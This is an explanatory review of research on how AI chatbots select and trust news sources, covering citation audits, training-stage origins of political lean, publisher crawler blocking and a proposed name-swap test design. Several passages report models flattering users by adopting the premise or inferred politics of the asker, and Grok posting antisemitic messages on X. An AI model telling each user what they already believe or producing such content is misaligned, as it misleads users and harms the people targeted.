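NPR, the American public radio network, found a similar problem with a different set of sites. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes the investigation, which NPR published four days before the midterms. NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the House of Representatives, and 19 of the responses, about half, cited a network of ten supposed local news sites, each promoting one Democrat. The security firm VisionHeight identified a larger group of 37 sites, including these ten, that mostly promote Democrats. NPR couldn't find out who runs them.

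In one test, NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District care about affordability. It put the Democrat Sean McCann first, on the grounds that he had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. Its pages also carry a label in their code that identifies them to software as news articles.

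ChatGPT's reason may have been true. But a candidate with a website devoted to his policies will usually have more published detail than an opponent without one, so a rule that favors detail rewards publishing more of it. The rule is neutral between parties, and a Republican network could exploit it equally well. NPR tested only the pro-Democratic sites, so its test can't show whether a Republican network would have had the same success.

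### State and exile media in Persian

Outside the United States, the sources that matter may not divide into left and right. *How five AI models source Iran-related information in Persian* reports a pilot study by Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation, and its partner Gazzetta. They asked five models with web search switched on about six topics in Iranian politics, including protests, the nuclear programme and the compulsory hijab.

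They asked the models about each topic in six ways: a neutral question, a question about the future, two leading questions, and two requests to check a claim. One leading question used the terms of the Iranian state and the other those of the opposition, and the claims also came one from each side. This made 36 Persian prompts for each model, plus 12 in English for comparison.

| Model | State-aligned media | Exile media | Sources it used most |
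|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 2% | 7% | The Guardian, Euronews, Al Jazeera English |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 3% | Freedom House, Human Rights Watch, Wikipedia |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 20% | BBC Persian, Persian Wikipedia, Radio Zamaneh |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16% | 18% | BBC Persian, Khabarban, Radio Farda |
| Mistral | 16% | 17% | BBC Persian, Tabnak, Mehr News |

DeepSeek's and Mistral's models came closest to citing the two sides equally, but that doesn't make them the fairest, because a censored state outlet and an independent one may deserve quite different levels of trust on the subject of protests. The categories are also debatable, since Factnameh counts BBC Persian, which belongs to the British public broadcaster, as exile media.

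Claude's reliance on Freedom House and Human Rights Watch is rare evidence of how a chatbot uses campaign groups. Both organisations document abuses and press governments to change. Claude cited such groups, along with think tanks and academic work, more than the other models did. This study can't show whether Claude would rely as much on a campaign group whose conclusions suited the Iranian government.

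Factnameh considers the effect of how a question is worded more important than the shares. ChatGPT and Claude tended to treat the premise of a leading question as one claim among several, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral's models often adopted it. Those models could be highly critical of the state when asked neutrally, but their answers could match the state's account when the question used its terms for protest, such as "sedition" and "hybrid war". In the affected answers, the wording also led the search to sources that matched it.

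A model that behaves this way applies a different standard for each user. A supporter and an opponent of the government could ask about the same protest and each receive sources that confirm what they already think, while an audit that averaged the two sets of sources would find a balanced mix.

The study is small, with one response from each model to each prompt, and Factnameh presents it as a pilot. Mistral's model also changed partway through, after a technical problem. The researchers rated each answer from 0 to 3, with 1 for answers aligned with the state, 2 for balanced answers and 3 for answers that challenge the state. The ratings describe an answer's position, not its accuracy, so a higher rating isn't necessarily better. One advantage over counting citations is that an answer could cite a state outlet and still get a 2 or 3 if it examined the outlet's claims critically.

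### Why citation counts can't isolate a model's judgement

The number of times a chatbot cites a group of sources is the product of two quantities:

**citations = pages it could have cited × share of those pages that it did cite**

Only the second can reflect the model's opinion of the sources. In NewsGuard's audit, 61 answers cited left-leaning sites and 20 cited right-leaning ones. The table combines these figures with invented numbers of relevant articles and assumes, for simplicity, that each answer cited one article and no article was cited twice.

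| Left-leaning articles available | Right-leaning articles available | Share of left-leaning articles cited | Share of right-leaning articles cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 61% | 20% |
| 305 | 100 | 20% | 20% |
| 610 | 100 | 10% | 20% |

The same citations could come from a chatbot that favours the left, neither side, or the right. NewsGuard's remark that the progressive networks published much more makes the first possibility unlikely, but it doesn't show which of the other two is closer to the truth.

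Chatbots may cite unreliable pages because reliable ones are scarce. Some studies have claimed that Russia deliberately floods the web with propaganda so that chatbots will repeat it. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small study of chatbots that cited sites linked to the Kremlin, found little evidence of this. It suggests that such citations can result from data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Reliable pages can also disappear. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that when researchers at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, asked chatbots about elections, they got many broken links, a lot of them to government sources. The Trump administration had removed various publications on election security. An audit that counted only working links would underestimate how often the chatbots cited the government.

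Sometimes a page exists but the chatbot can't read it or isn't allowed to. *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a study by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), put 2,100 questions based on BBC reports to six chatbots. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its responses, GPT-5 in 0.2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. The researchers attribute the difference largely to whether a company complies with the BBC's restrictions on AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages.

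That finding suggests another explanation for the Persian results. BBC Persian was the most-used source for the three models that cited exile media most, but it wasn't among the top sources for ChatGPT or Claude. Those two may therefore have cited exile media less partly because of access, rather than any judgment about the credibility of exile journalists.

A chatbot that can't open a paywalled article may cite a free copy or another outlet's summary instead. This could partly explain why Claude often cited Yahoo in the Senate study, since Yahoo republishes articles from many other outlets. An auditor who gave every Yahoo link the same political score would miss the political leanings of the original sources.

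Search engines also rank the pages before the model sees them. Zhang and colleagues looked at sites that appeared in both an AI response and the ordinary search results for the same query. These sites most often ranked first, in 23 percent of cases on Bing and 15 percent on Google. The AI services may have followed the ranking, or they may select pages by similar criteria. In either case, any preference for certain sources could have begun with the search engine.

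Language also affects the ranking. When Stanford HAI's researchers asked questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. BBC Hindi had reported 7 percent, but the model found an English-language shipping industry website that gave 10 to 12 percent, and answered 10. The model most likely used an industry source instead of a news source because its search never found the BBC article.

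The auditor's questions affect which sources a chatbot cites as much as any of these factors do. Trending searches, Senate races, requests for a recommendation and questions about a congressional district all bring up different sources. NewsGuard and NPR both asked about contests that partisan sites had targeted, so they were bound to find more of those sites than a study of celebrity news would.

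An auditor who has the full list of pages a chatbot saw can calculate what share of each side's pages it cited. Zhang and colleagues recorded only the citations that users see, and they recommend that future audits examine the earlier steps. Even with the full list, an auditor could miss bias in the queries, which the model wrote. A chatbot that searched for "sedition" and then chose fairly among the results would look impartial by this measure. The pages may also differ in quality, so the auditor would still have to judge how reliable each source is. The controlled experiments by Dai and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues give much stronger evidence that a name alone changes a model's choice than any count of citations does.

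## Where unequal treatment comes from

A model could learn to trust some sources more than others from its training text, from the later training that turns it into a chatbot, or from a customer's additions. The instructions it receives and the sources its search can reach can also bias its choices. Researchers have some evidence on each of these, but most of it concerns the political opinions a model expresses, not how it judges sources. The two may be connected, since a model that absorbs one side's arguments could also absorb that side's opinion of the press, but these studies rarely test for that.

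### Training text

Pre-training, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text and produces a base model. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of the open models OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used two other language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

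| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo) | Pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo) | Late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon) | Pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix (OLMo) | Example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix (OLMo) | Preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

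Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the imbalance is greatest in the two that developers used after pre-training. The true ratios may be higher, because the labelling models missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

Ceron and colleagues also compared positions in the data with the models' own positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The correlation averaged 0.88, though for Pythia it wasn't statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the data caused the models' positions, because the positions in the four pre-training datasets are so similar (average correlation 0.96) that a model would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own.

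An essay in favour of the welfare state also contains no information about which newspapers to believe. Khan and colleagues looked for a more direct link by counting the documents in ten widely used collections of training text that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". If models simply learned to associate the two, outlets with high counts should rank highly. But Fox News had a high count and a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks.

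This rules out only the simplest explanation. A document that accuses Fox News of abandoning journalistic standards counts the same as one that praises it for upholding them, so an outlet with a bad reputation could have a high count and still rank low. A better check would classify what each document says about the outlet. The developers of the tested models also haven't published their training data, so Khan and colleagues had to assume that it overlaps with the public collections.

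Other evidence points to the training text. Models from different companies ranked sources similarly whenever they had strong preferences, and Khan and colleagues suggest this is because the models learned from many of the same web pages. The companies may also have used similar methods later in training, so the similar rankings don't prove that the training text is the cause.

### Training after the base model

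After pre-training, developers train the model to answer questions, follow instructions and prefer some answers to others. This post-training can change how strongly the model responds to source names. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on the same Llama base: Meta's chat version and DeepSeek-Llama, which was trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model. When the models chose between articles labelled with American, European and Chinese outlets, the spread in outlets' win rates was 14.6 percentage points for Meta's version and 0.6 for DeepSeek-Llama. For academic journals and conferences, the spread was smaller for Meta's version, at 6.9 points, than for DeepSeek-Llama, at 10.8.

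Since both models started from the same base, the difference must have arisen afterwards. But this is a single pair of models, and the spread measures how strong a model's preferences are, not which outlets it prefers. The comparison also can't show whether post-training created the preferences in Meta's model or DeepSeek's training suppressed ones that the base already had.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with their chat versions. They described conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked each model which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and also asked the opposite question, so that a model couldn't appear biased just by preferring the first answer.

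Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China as a base model, but after post-training it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven families shifted in the direction one might expect from the developer's country, with Chinese companies' models moving towards China and Western companies' models moving away from it. But only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China, and six out of seven could easily arise by chance. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the base models may also have had preferences that a multiple-choice test didn't bring out.

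By contrast, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that post-training mostly preserved the social stereotypes that three model families had acquired in pre-training, with modest changes in their strength. Post-training may affect stereotypes differently from views of countries, and no comparable study has tracked views of news outlets through every stage of training.

Post-training can also exaggerate an imbalance in its own data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained base models on survey questions that Democrats and Republicans usually answer differently, and varied the share of answers that came from each side. They then calculated:

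**agreement with Democrats = answers matching Democrats / (answers matching Democrats + answers matching Republicans)**

If 70 percent of the training answers are Democratic, a model that reproduced the mixture would score 0.70. When the models answered reworded versions of the training questions without reasoning first, they generally leaned the same way as the mixture, but further. When they reasoned before answering, the exaggeration mostly disappeared but the lean remained. On questions the training hadn't covered, the models shifted the same way but by less.

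An existing lean can be hard to remove. A second round of training on balanced example answers brought the models back to about 0.5. But direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, left them close to where they started, even with balanced data. Developers therefore can't assume that adding a balanced dataset at the end will cancel an earlier imbalance.

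### The models that score answers

Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score a chatbot's answers during post-training. The chatbot learns to produce answers that score well, so it may pick up the reward model's preferences.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, gave three open reward models 13,855 pairs of political statements. For each pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo had written a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the largest model had the largest gap.

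Reward models do not appear left-leaning on every test. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores that seven open reward models gave to possible survey answers with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education, which is not the usual profile of a progressive. This disagreement with the earlier study probably has more to do with the tests than with the choice of models, because both studies included the model UltraRM and Elle found that the seven models ranked the groups similarly.

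Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models inherit values from the base model they are built on, as well as from the people whose choices they learn from. One developer trained two reward models on the same human choices, building one on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the Llama-based model favored "Freedom".

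None of these studies tested whether reward models favour particular sources. A researcher could test this by having a reward model score the same answer twice, changing only the outlet it cites. If answers citing the *Guardian* consistently scored higher than otherwise identical answers citing the *Telegraph*, training with that reward model would push a chatbot towards citing the *Guardian*.

### Fine-tuning on think-tank pages

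Companies and campaign groups can train an existing model further on their own material. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, July 2026) reports the effects of training GPT-4.1 this way on pages from American think tanks.

One copy learned from 147 questions and answers published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and the Tax Foundation, mostly about taxes and the economy. Another learned from 92 published by the progressive Center for American Progress and Economic Policy Institute, about guns, immigration and the minimum wage. The researchers kept the organisations' answers word for word. A GPT-4.1 judge then rated each copy's responses on other subjects, using a scale from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing).

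| Subject | Original model | Change after conservative and libertarian pages | Change after progressive pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and nature | 0.63 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| Health and medicine | 0.58 | −0.05 | +0.14 |
| Non-Western politics | 0.55 | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Cultural taste | 0.54 | −0.05 | +0.11 |
| Average of ten subjects | 0.58 | −0.07 | +0.11 |
| Neutral comparison questions | 0.51 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

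Training on tax policy changed the model's answers on the environment but hardly affected its answers to questions with no political content. On prompts designed to draw out extreme views, the share of highly extreme responses rose from 0.4 percent for the original model to 24.7 percent after training on the conservative and libertarian pages and 5.1 percent after training on the progressive ones.

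Those two figures aren't a fair comparison of left and right, because the sets of pages differed in size and subject and the researchers trained only one model on each. The progressive pages also included material on criminal justice, so some of the test subjects weren't entirely new to that model. Graham and colleagues conclude only that the effect doesn't depend on AI-written text, which they had used in their main experiments.

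In those experiments, the researchers controlled the content more tightly by having an AI model answer the same 200 economics questions from a left-leaning and a right-leaning perspective. The answers avoided parties, politicians and partisan slogans, but training on them still shifted the model's views on unrelated subjects. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data weakened the shifts, but two of the ten subjects still showed a significant shift after the right-leaning training, and all ten did after the left-leaning training.

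A trade association that trained a model on its own policy papers might therefore change how the model discusses many other topics. Graham and colleagues didn't ask their models to judge sources, so it's unclear whether the model would also rate the association's allies as more trustworthy. The closest evidence comes from Elbouanani and colleagues, who found that training a model on Wikipedia or Grokipedia changed how readily it accepted arguments from left-leaning and right-leaning users.

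### Which outlets let AI companies in

Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to avoid, and many publishers now use it to turn away AI companies. According to a Wired report quoted in beSpacific's *Most Top News Sites Block AI Bots*, more than 88 percent of leading American news outlets did so by early 2024, but the rate was far lower among right-wing outlets. Wired found that Fox News, the Daily Caller and Breitbart blocked none of the most prominent AI crawlers. Jon Gillham, the head of the AI-detection company Originality AI, speculated that right-wing outlets might want models to absorb more conservative text while liberal outlets withheld theirs. Most of the right-wing sites didn't answer Wired's questions about their motives.

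A later list is more mixed. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* covers 11 AI crawlers and the 50 biggest news sites. The sites that blocked all 11 crawlers included the *New York Times*, the BBC and HuffPost, but also the *Daily Mail*, the *Telegraph* and the *New York Post*. Those that allowed all 11 included Fox News and GB News, but also the *Independent* and Politico.

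News sites differ more clearly by reliability than by politics in whether they block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, selected using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. Among those with a working robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so was 23 percent in September 2023.

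The rankings by Khan and colleagues suggest that this blocking doesn't decide which outlets models trust, since Fox News ranks low although it allows access, and the BBC ranks high although it blocks it. One reason may be that blocking doesn't remove text that companies collected earlier, or what other websites say about an outlet. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues couldn't test whether the blocking had changed the models' training data because they had no access to it.

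Blocking is more likely to affect which pages a chatbot can read and cite today. Publishers often treat training and search differently. FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* counts 39 large publishers that completely block GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training text, but only 16 that block its search crawler. An outlet can therefore keep its articles out of future training and still appear in ChatGPT's answers. The Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers?* also points out that compliance with robots.txt is voluntary.

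Licensing deals can give a chatbot access that robots.txt appears to deny. The German publisher Axel Springer has a deal that lets OpenAI answer questions using its news. Axel Springer owns both Politico and Business Insider, but Press Gazette lists Politico as allowing all 11 crawlers and Business Insider as blocking them all. FT Strategies counts 30 AI or AI-search deals among the publishers it studied, but one deal may cover several titles with different politics, so the count alone can't show a political tilt. An auditor would need to know which titles each deal covers and whether the chatbot ranks licensed articles higher.

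### Instructions about the media

A system prompt can change how a model treats sources without new training. The best-known example is Grok's, because xAI began publishing its prompts in May 2025. In the prompt for Grok's replies on X, xAI told the model to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".

In early July 2025, xAI added an instruction for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and another not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, some praising Hitler. xAI then removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims but kept the one about the media. It later blamed the messages on separate instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering.

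Because xAI changed several instructions within days, the episode can't show what effect the line about the media had. Running Grok on the same questions with and without that line would show its effect. For someone with access to the model, this instruction is the easiest cause in this section to test.

The line mentions no party, so it could apply equally to the *New York Times* and Fox News, but it singles out the press. A company's press release or a campaigner's post on X can be just as subjective as a newspaper column, so a model that discounts only the column isn't judging all three by the same standard. The effect also depends on which outlets the model counts as "the media".

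Users' own words can act like instructions too. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left on standard political questionnaires but moved right when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. Shifts to the right were about eight times as large as shifts to the left. The study interprets this as a sign that the models adapt to their audience and have no fixed ideology. The imbalance may partly arise because models that already lean left have more room to move right. Either way, a model's apparent trust in an outlet may depend on who seems to be asking, just as it changed when Yang and Menczer told models to answer as Democrats or Republicans.

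### Whether models are tracking accuracy

These explanations assume that a bias exists. Models might instead rate some outlets higher because those outlets are more accurate, and politically balanced panels do find that conservatives share more low-quality news on average.

A result from Fulay and colleagues seems to support this explanation. They trained 12 reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using material such as science questions and everyday facts. They found little political content in this material and removed it. Eleven of the 12 models still scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. A much simpler model based only on short word sequences didn't show the same pattern on most of the datasets, so writing style probably isn't the main cause.

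But accuracy doesn't seem to explain the pattern across topics very well. The lean to the left was strongest on labour unions, while right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty. Facts matter to all three debates, but no set of science questions can settle whether the state should execute murderers. The base models may already have associated certain political views with people who get facts right, which would also be a kind of reputation.

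Differences in the outlets' accuracy probably explain part of the gap between the average ratings of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. They can't explain why models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than other reliable ones, or why a site's popularity affected their judgments when its reliability didn't.

The two explanations also overlap, because an outlet often earns its reputation by being accurate. A model that repeats what people say about newspapers will be right about many of them, but it will misjudge those whose reputation no longer matches their record.

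### Separating reputation from reliability

It is hard to separate the effects of reputation and accuracy using real outlets such as the BBC, because researchers can't change an outlet's reputation while keeping its record the same. With invented outlets, they can set each one separately. They would write training text in which some outlets report facts correctly 95 percent of the time and others 60 percent. Other documents would praise half of the outlets in each group and disparage the rest. The text would also have to contain the facts themselves, for instance in invented public records, so that the model could learn which outlets had been right.

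After training on this material, the model would see new claims from each outlet and estimate how likely they are to be true. The results might look like this:

| | Praised outlets | Disparaged outlets |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent accurate | 80% | 45% |
| 60 percent accurate | 70% | 35% |

In this invented example, praise raises the model's average trust by 35 percentage points (from 40 to 75), while a much better record raises it by only 10 (from 52.5 to 62.5). The model has learned mostly from reputation. If it had learned from reliability, trust would differ a lot between the rows and only a little between the columns.

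To test for political bias, the researchers would give half of the outlets in each cell conservative editorials and the other half progressive ones. Any difference between the two halves would be due to politics, since their records and reputations would match. The researchers would also reassign the names for each of several copies of the model, to check whether a name such as the "Patriot Herald" had an effect of its own.

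The experiment with TechNews and BusinessNews suggests that this could work, since the model there learned to follow one outlet without anyone praising it. But it learned this from other passages that agreed with the outlet. If most of the training text takes one side of a dispute, the model will treat outlets on that side as reliable even when they are wrong. The researchers should include some facts on which the public records contradict most of the other documents, and check whether the model follows outlets that match the records or outlets that match the majority.

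Researchers need a different test to find the stage of training at which a real preference arises. The OLMo 3 release includes its training data and versions of the model from several points in training. Researchers could give each version the same articles under different outlets' names. A preference already present in the base model must come from pre-training. If a preference appears only in a later version, it must come from the training between the two, provided that the base model can do the task well enough to reveal a preference.

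## How to test a model for unequal treatment

To test whether a model judges sources by one standard, a tester has to put different source names on the same text and choose sources that deserve about the same trust. None of the studies described so far does both for progressive, conservative, corporate and activist sources. Loi swapped organisations between texts but didn't match them for fame or expertise. The design below does both, and its main part takes about 14,000 requests per model, which a short program can send.

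### Choosing and matching the sources

The tester should start from someone else's list of which sources lean which way, because testers who label the sources themselves could choose labels that give the result they expect. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) classifies 72 American think tanks as left-leaning, 49 as right-leaning and 104 as non-ideological. It classifies them first by scores based on the positions organisations took on bills in Congress between 2005 and 2016, then by membership of the State Policy Network, a conservative association, and finally by keywords in mission statements. Membership of a progressive network didn't count in the same way, so a small conservative institute could be labelled in one more way than a small progressive one. A tester can avoid this imbalance by using only think tanks that have a score based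 on their positions on bills.

Companies and campaign groups need their own pairs, since "corporate" and "activist" are not political sides. A tester could pair a chemical makers' association with a group that campaigns against pollution. A workable set of 16 organisations has four progressive think tanks, four conservative think tanks, four trade associations and four campaign groups, two progressive and two conservative.

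The members of each pair should be about equally famous and expert. Kim and colleagues collected each think tank's age, revenue and number of publications, which roughly indicate fame, and the share of its documents that cite scientific research, which roughly indicates expertise. The tester should also ask the model what it knows about each organisation and drop any the model can't identify.

Citations from other think tanks would be a poor measure for matching. Kim and colleagues found that left-leaning think tanks cite one another about ten times as often as they cite right-leaning ones, while right-leaning think tanks cite one another a little more than twice as often as they cite left-leaning ones. A think tank's citation count therefore depends partly on how large its political side is and how much that side cites its own members.

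Track records are the hardest to match, because news raters mostly ignore these organisations. The tester could take 50 factual claims from each organisation's reports on the subject and have two people check them with its name hidden. A score of 90 percent from 50 claims could easily be off by 8 points, so this check can rule out only large differences in accuracy.

To keep real sources' reputations from affecting the result, the tester can invent two institutes with the same age, size and record of accuracy, and describe one as progressive and the other as conservative. The tester should use each institute's name equally often with each label, in case one name sounds more respectable. If the model still rates the progressive and conservative institutes differently, it is reacting to the political label. A third invented institute with no stated politics shows how an unfamiliar name alone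 affects the rating.

### Writing the texts and sending the requests

The tester picks six issues and writes one text for each side, keeping the length, structure and kind of evidence similar. The model then rates these texts with no name attached. Any text that scores close to the top or bottom of the scale needs rewriting, because adding a name could then move its rating in only one direction, as happened in Germani and Spitale's study. The tester also writes a second wording of each text, for a total of 24.

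Every text then appears under all 19 names, 16 real and three invented, and once with no name as the unattributed baseline. For each named version, the tester asks three questions:

- How well do the reasons and evidence support the conclusion?
- How far would you rely on this organisation for facts about this subject?
- How likely is it that this organisation published this text?

Each question goes in a separate request, because a model that has just expressed doubts about who wrote a text might carry them over into its rating of the argument. Only the first question makes sense for the version with no name. With ten repeats, the test needs 24 × 19 × 3 × 10 = 13,680 requests for the named versions and 24 × 10 = 240 for the version with no name.

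Every request should also start a new conversation, since Loi had to withdraw his first results after finding that the model had access to its earlier ratings. Chatbot memory can cause the same problem across conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Princeton research centre CITP, describes an audit in which 160 Americans asked ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. To isolate the effect of a name, a tester should turn memory off, but repeating part of the test with it on would be closer to what users see.

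The program should send the requests in random order, put the source's name before the text in half of them and after it in the rest, and use several wordings of each question. If the model has to choose between two texts, the program should show each pair in both orders.

Finally, the tester publishes the plan before collecting any ratings. The plan should name the main comparisons, because 16 organisations form 120 pairs, and about six of those would show a statistically significant gap at the usual 5 percent level even if the model treated all the organisations alike. It should also state how many times each request will run, the largest gap that would still count as equal treatment, and how to count refusals. If a model refuses to rate one organisation's texts more often than another's, that difference is itself a result, and discarding the refusals would hide it.

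### Which comparison answers which question

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does this name raise or lower the rating? | The text with the name and the same text without it |
| Does the model treat two sources alike? | The source gap, averaged over all texts |
| Does its reaction depend on what the source argues? | The interaction: the source gap on one text minus the gap on the opposing text |
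| Does a political label alone matter? | The progressive and conservative invented institutes |
| Does the model make more mistakes about one source? | Error rates on claims whose truth is known |

A model makes a mistake if it rates the same argument differently depending on the source. Different ratings of the sources' credibility could be deserved, so the sources need to be matched. If the argument's rating falls only when the model also rates the source as unlikely to have published the text, the model is probably mixing up those two questions.

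Ratings can't show whether the model's trust in a source leads it to the right answer. Testing this requires short news stories already known to be true or false, such as reports of council votes or court rulings that anyone can look up. The stories should be too recent or obscure for the model to have learned them in training. The program randomly attaches each source label to both true and false stories, and the model judges whether each story is true.

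The test needs false stories as well as true ones, because a model that never flagged a story as doubtful would make no mistakes on the true ones. If a label makes the model flag more true stories and more false ones, the model has become stricter with that source in general. If it flags more true stories but no more false ones, the label has only made its judgement worse.

### A worked example

Suppose a model wrongly doubts true stories 12 percent of the time under label A and 18 percent of the time under label B, with 500 independent trials for each. That is 60 mistakes against 90, a gap of 6 percentage points. The standard error shows how much the gap would typically vary if someone repeated the test with new stories:

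**standard error = √(0.12 × 0.88/500 + 0.18 × 0.82/500) = 0.0225**

**95% interval = 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.0225 = 0.016 to 0.104**

The gap is therefore probably between 1.6 and 10.4 points. This range excludes zero, so the test is evidence of a real difference. If the labels had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in either direction in fewer than 1 percent of tests. Whether the difference is unfair depends on how well the sources match.

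An interval that includes zero may also include large gaps, so it doesn't prove that the model treats the labels alike. To support a claim of equal treatment, the tester has to choose a margin in advance and show that the whole interval lies inside it. Here the margin is 3 points, or 30 true stories in every 1,000.

| Trials per label | Doubted under A | Doubted under B | 95% interval for the gap | Conclusion |
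|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12% | 18% | 1.6 to 10.4 | There is a difference |
| 100 | 12% | 18% | −3.9 to 15.9 | Unclear |
| 500 | 15% | 16% | −3.5 to 5.5 | Unclear |
| 3,000 | 15% | 16% | −0.8 to 2.8 | Equal within the margin |
| 20,000 | 15% | 16% | 0.3 to 1.7 | A real difference, but within the margin |

With 100 trials per label, the 6-point gap is no longer statistically significant, although the true gap could be as large as 15 points. A company could therefore make its model look fair by running a small test. It could also run the test in the third row and then announce a margin of 6 points, so testers have to set the margin before they run the test.

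Showing that a model treats two labels equally can take thousands of trials. If the model really doubted 15 percent of true stories under both labels, a test with 3,000 trials per label would have about an 80 percent chance of putting the whole confidence interval for the difference inside the 3-point margin.

Asking a model about the same story repeatedly doesn't produce independent trials. If the model always doubts a particular story, asking ten times adds nothing to asking once, so 50 stories with ten repeats each may provide little more information than 50 single trials.

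Showing every story under both labels makes the test more precise, because differences between the stories cancel out. Suppose the model doubts 50 of 500 true stories under both labels, another 10 only under A, and another 40 only under B. The totals are still 60 and 90, but the interval narrows to between 3.3 and 8.7 points. The tester could now conclude that the gap is larger than the 3-point margin, which wasn't possible with the original interval.

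### Looking beyond politics: entertainment news

A model can treat sources unequally in ways unrelated to political leaning. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) measured how often four models called true stories fake. The stories came from GossipCop, a collection of mostly celebrity coverage, and included 1,421 entertainment stories and 379 hard news stories, such as a report on the toxicology findings after Prince's death.

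| Model | Entertainment news called fake | Hard news called fake | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 10.1 (6.8 to 13.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 8.8 (4.9 to 12.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 (−1.2 to 1.5) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 (−0.8 to 1.2) |

DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models were clearly harder on entertainment news. The intervals for Claude and Gemini are narrow and would both have fitted within a margin of 2 points, but Lai didn't set a margin. Two points would have been generous, since it is more than either model's error rate. Claude made only five mistakes on hard news, and Gemini made three.

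Lai measured the share of fake stories caught for only one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which recognised about half of 347. Claude and Gemini made few mistakes on true stories, but without the same measurement for them, we can't tell whether they judged well or rarely called anything fake.

The two groups contained different stories, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of genre the way a name swap isolates the effect of a name. A celebrity's break-up, for example, may be harder to confirm than an arrest warrant. In a sample of 85 mistakes, the models' explanations often described private life as impossible to verify (34 percent) or entertainment journalism as unreliable in general (25 percent), and a few did both. To test whether writing style caused the mistakes, Lai had 50 entertainment stories rewritten to sound like hard news. DeepSeek's model called five of them fake both before and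 after, while GPT-5.2 went from 11 to 16. The rewrites were also about 40 percent shorter, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of style.

Telling DeepSeek's model that it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism corrected 77 of its 155 mistakes without reducing the share of fake stories it caught. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the same instruction corrected only three of 33 mistakes and introduced seven new ones. A fix that works on one model therefore needs testing on others.

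Lai also found that setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a model consistent. When Lai reran the 249 entertainment news stories that DeepSeek's model had misjudged, using the same prompt, the model changed its answer on 94 of them, or 38 percent. That figure overstates how unstable the model is, because the stories it got wrong probably included many borderline cases. Even so, a tester who tried two labels on different days could mistake this variation for the effect of a label.

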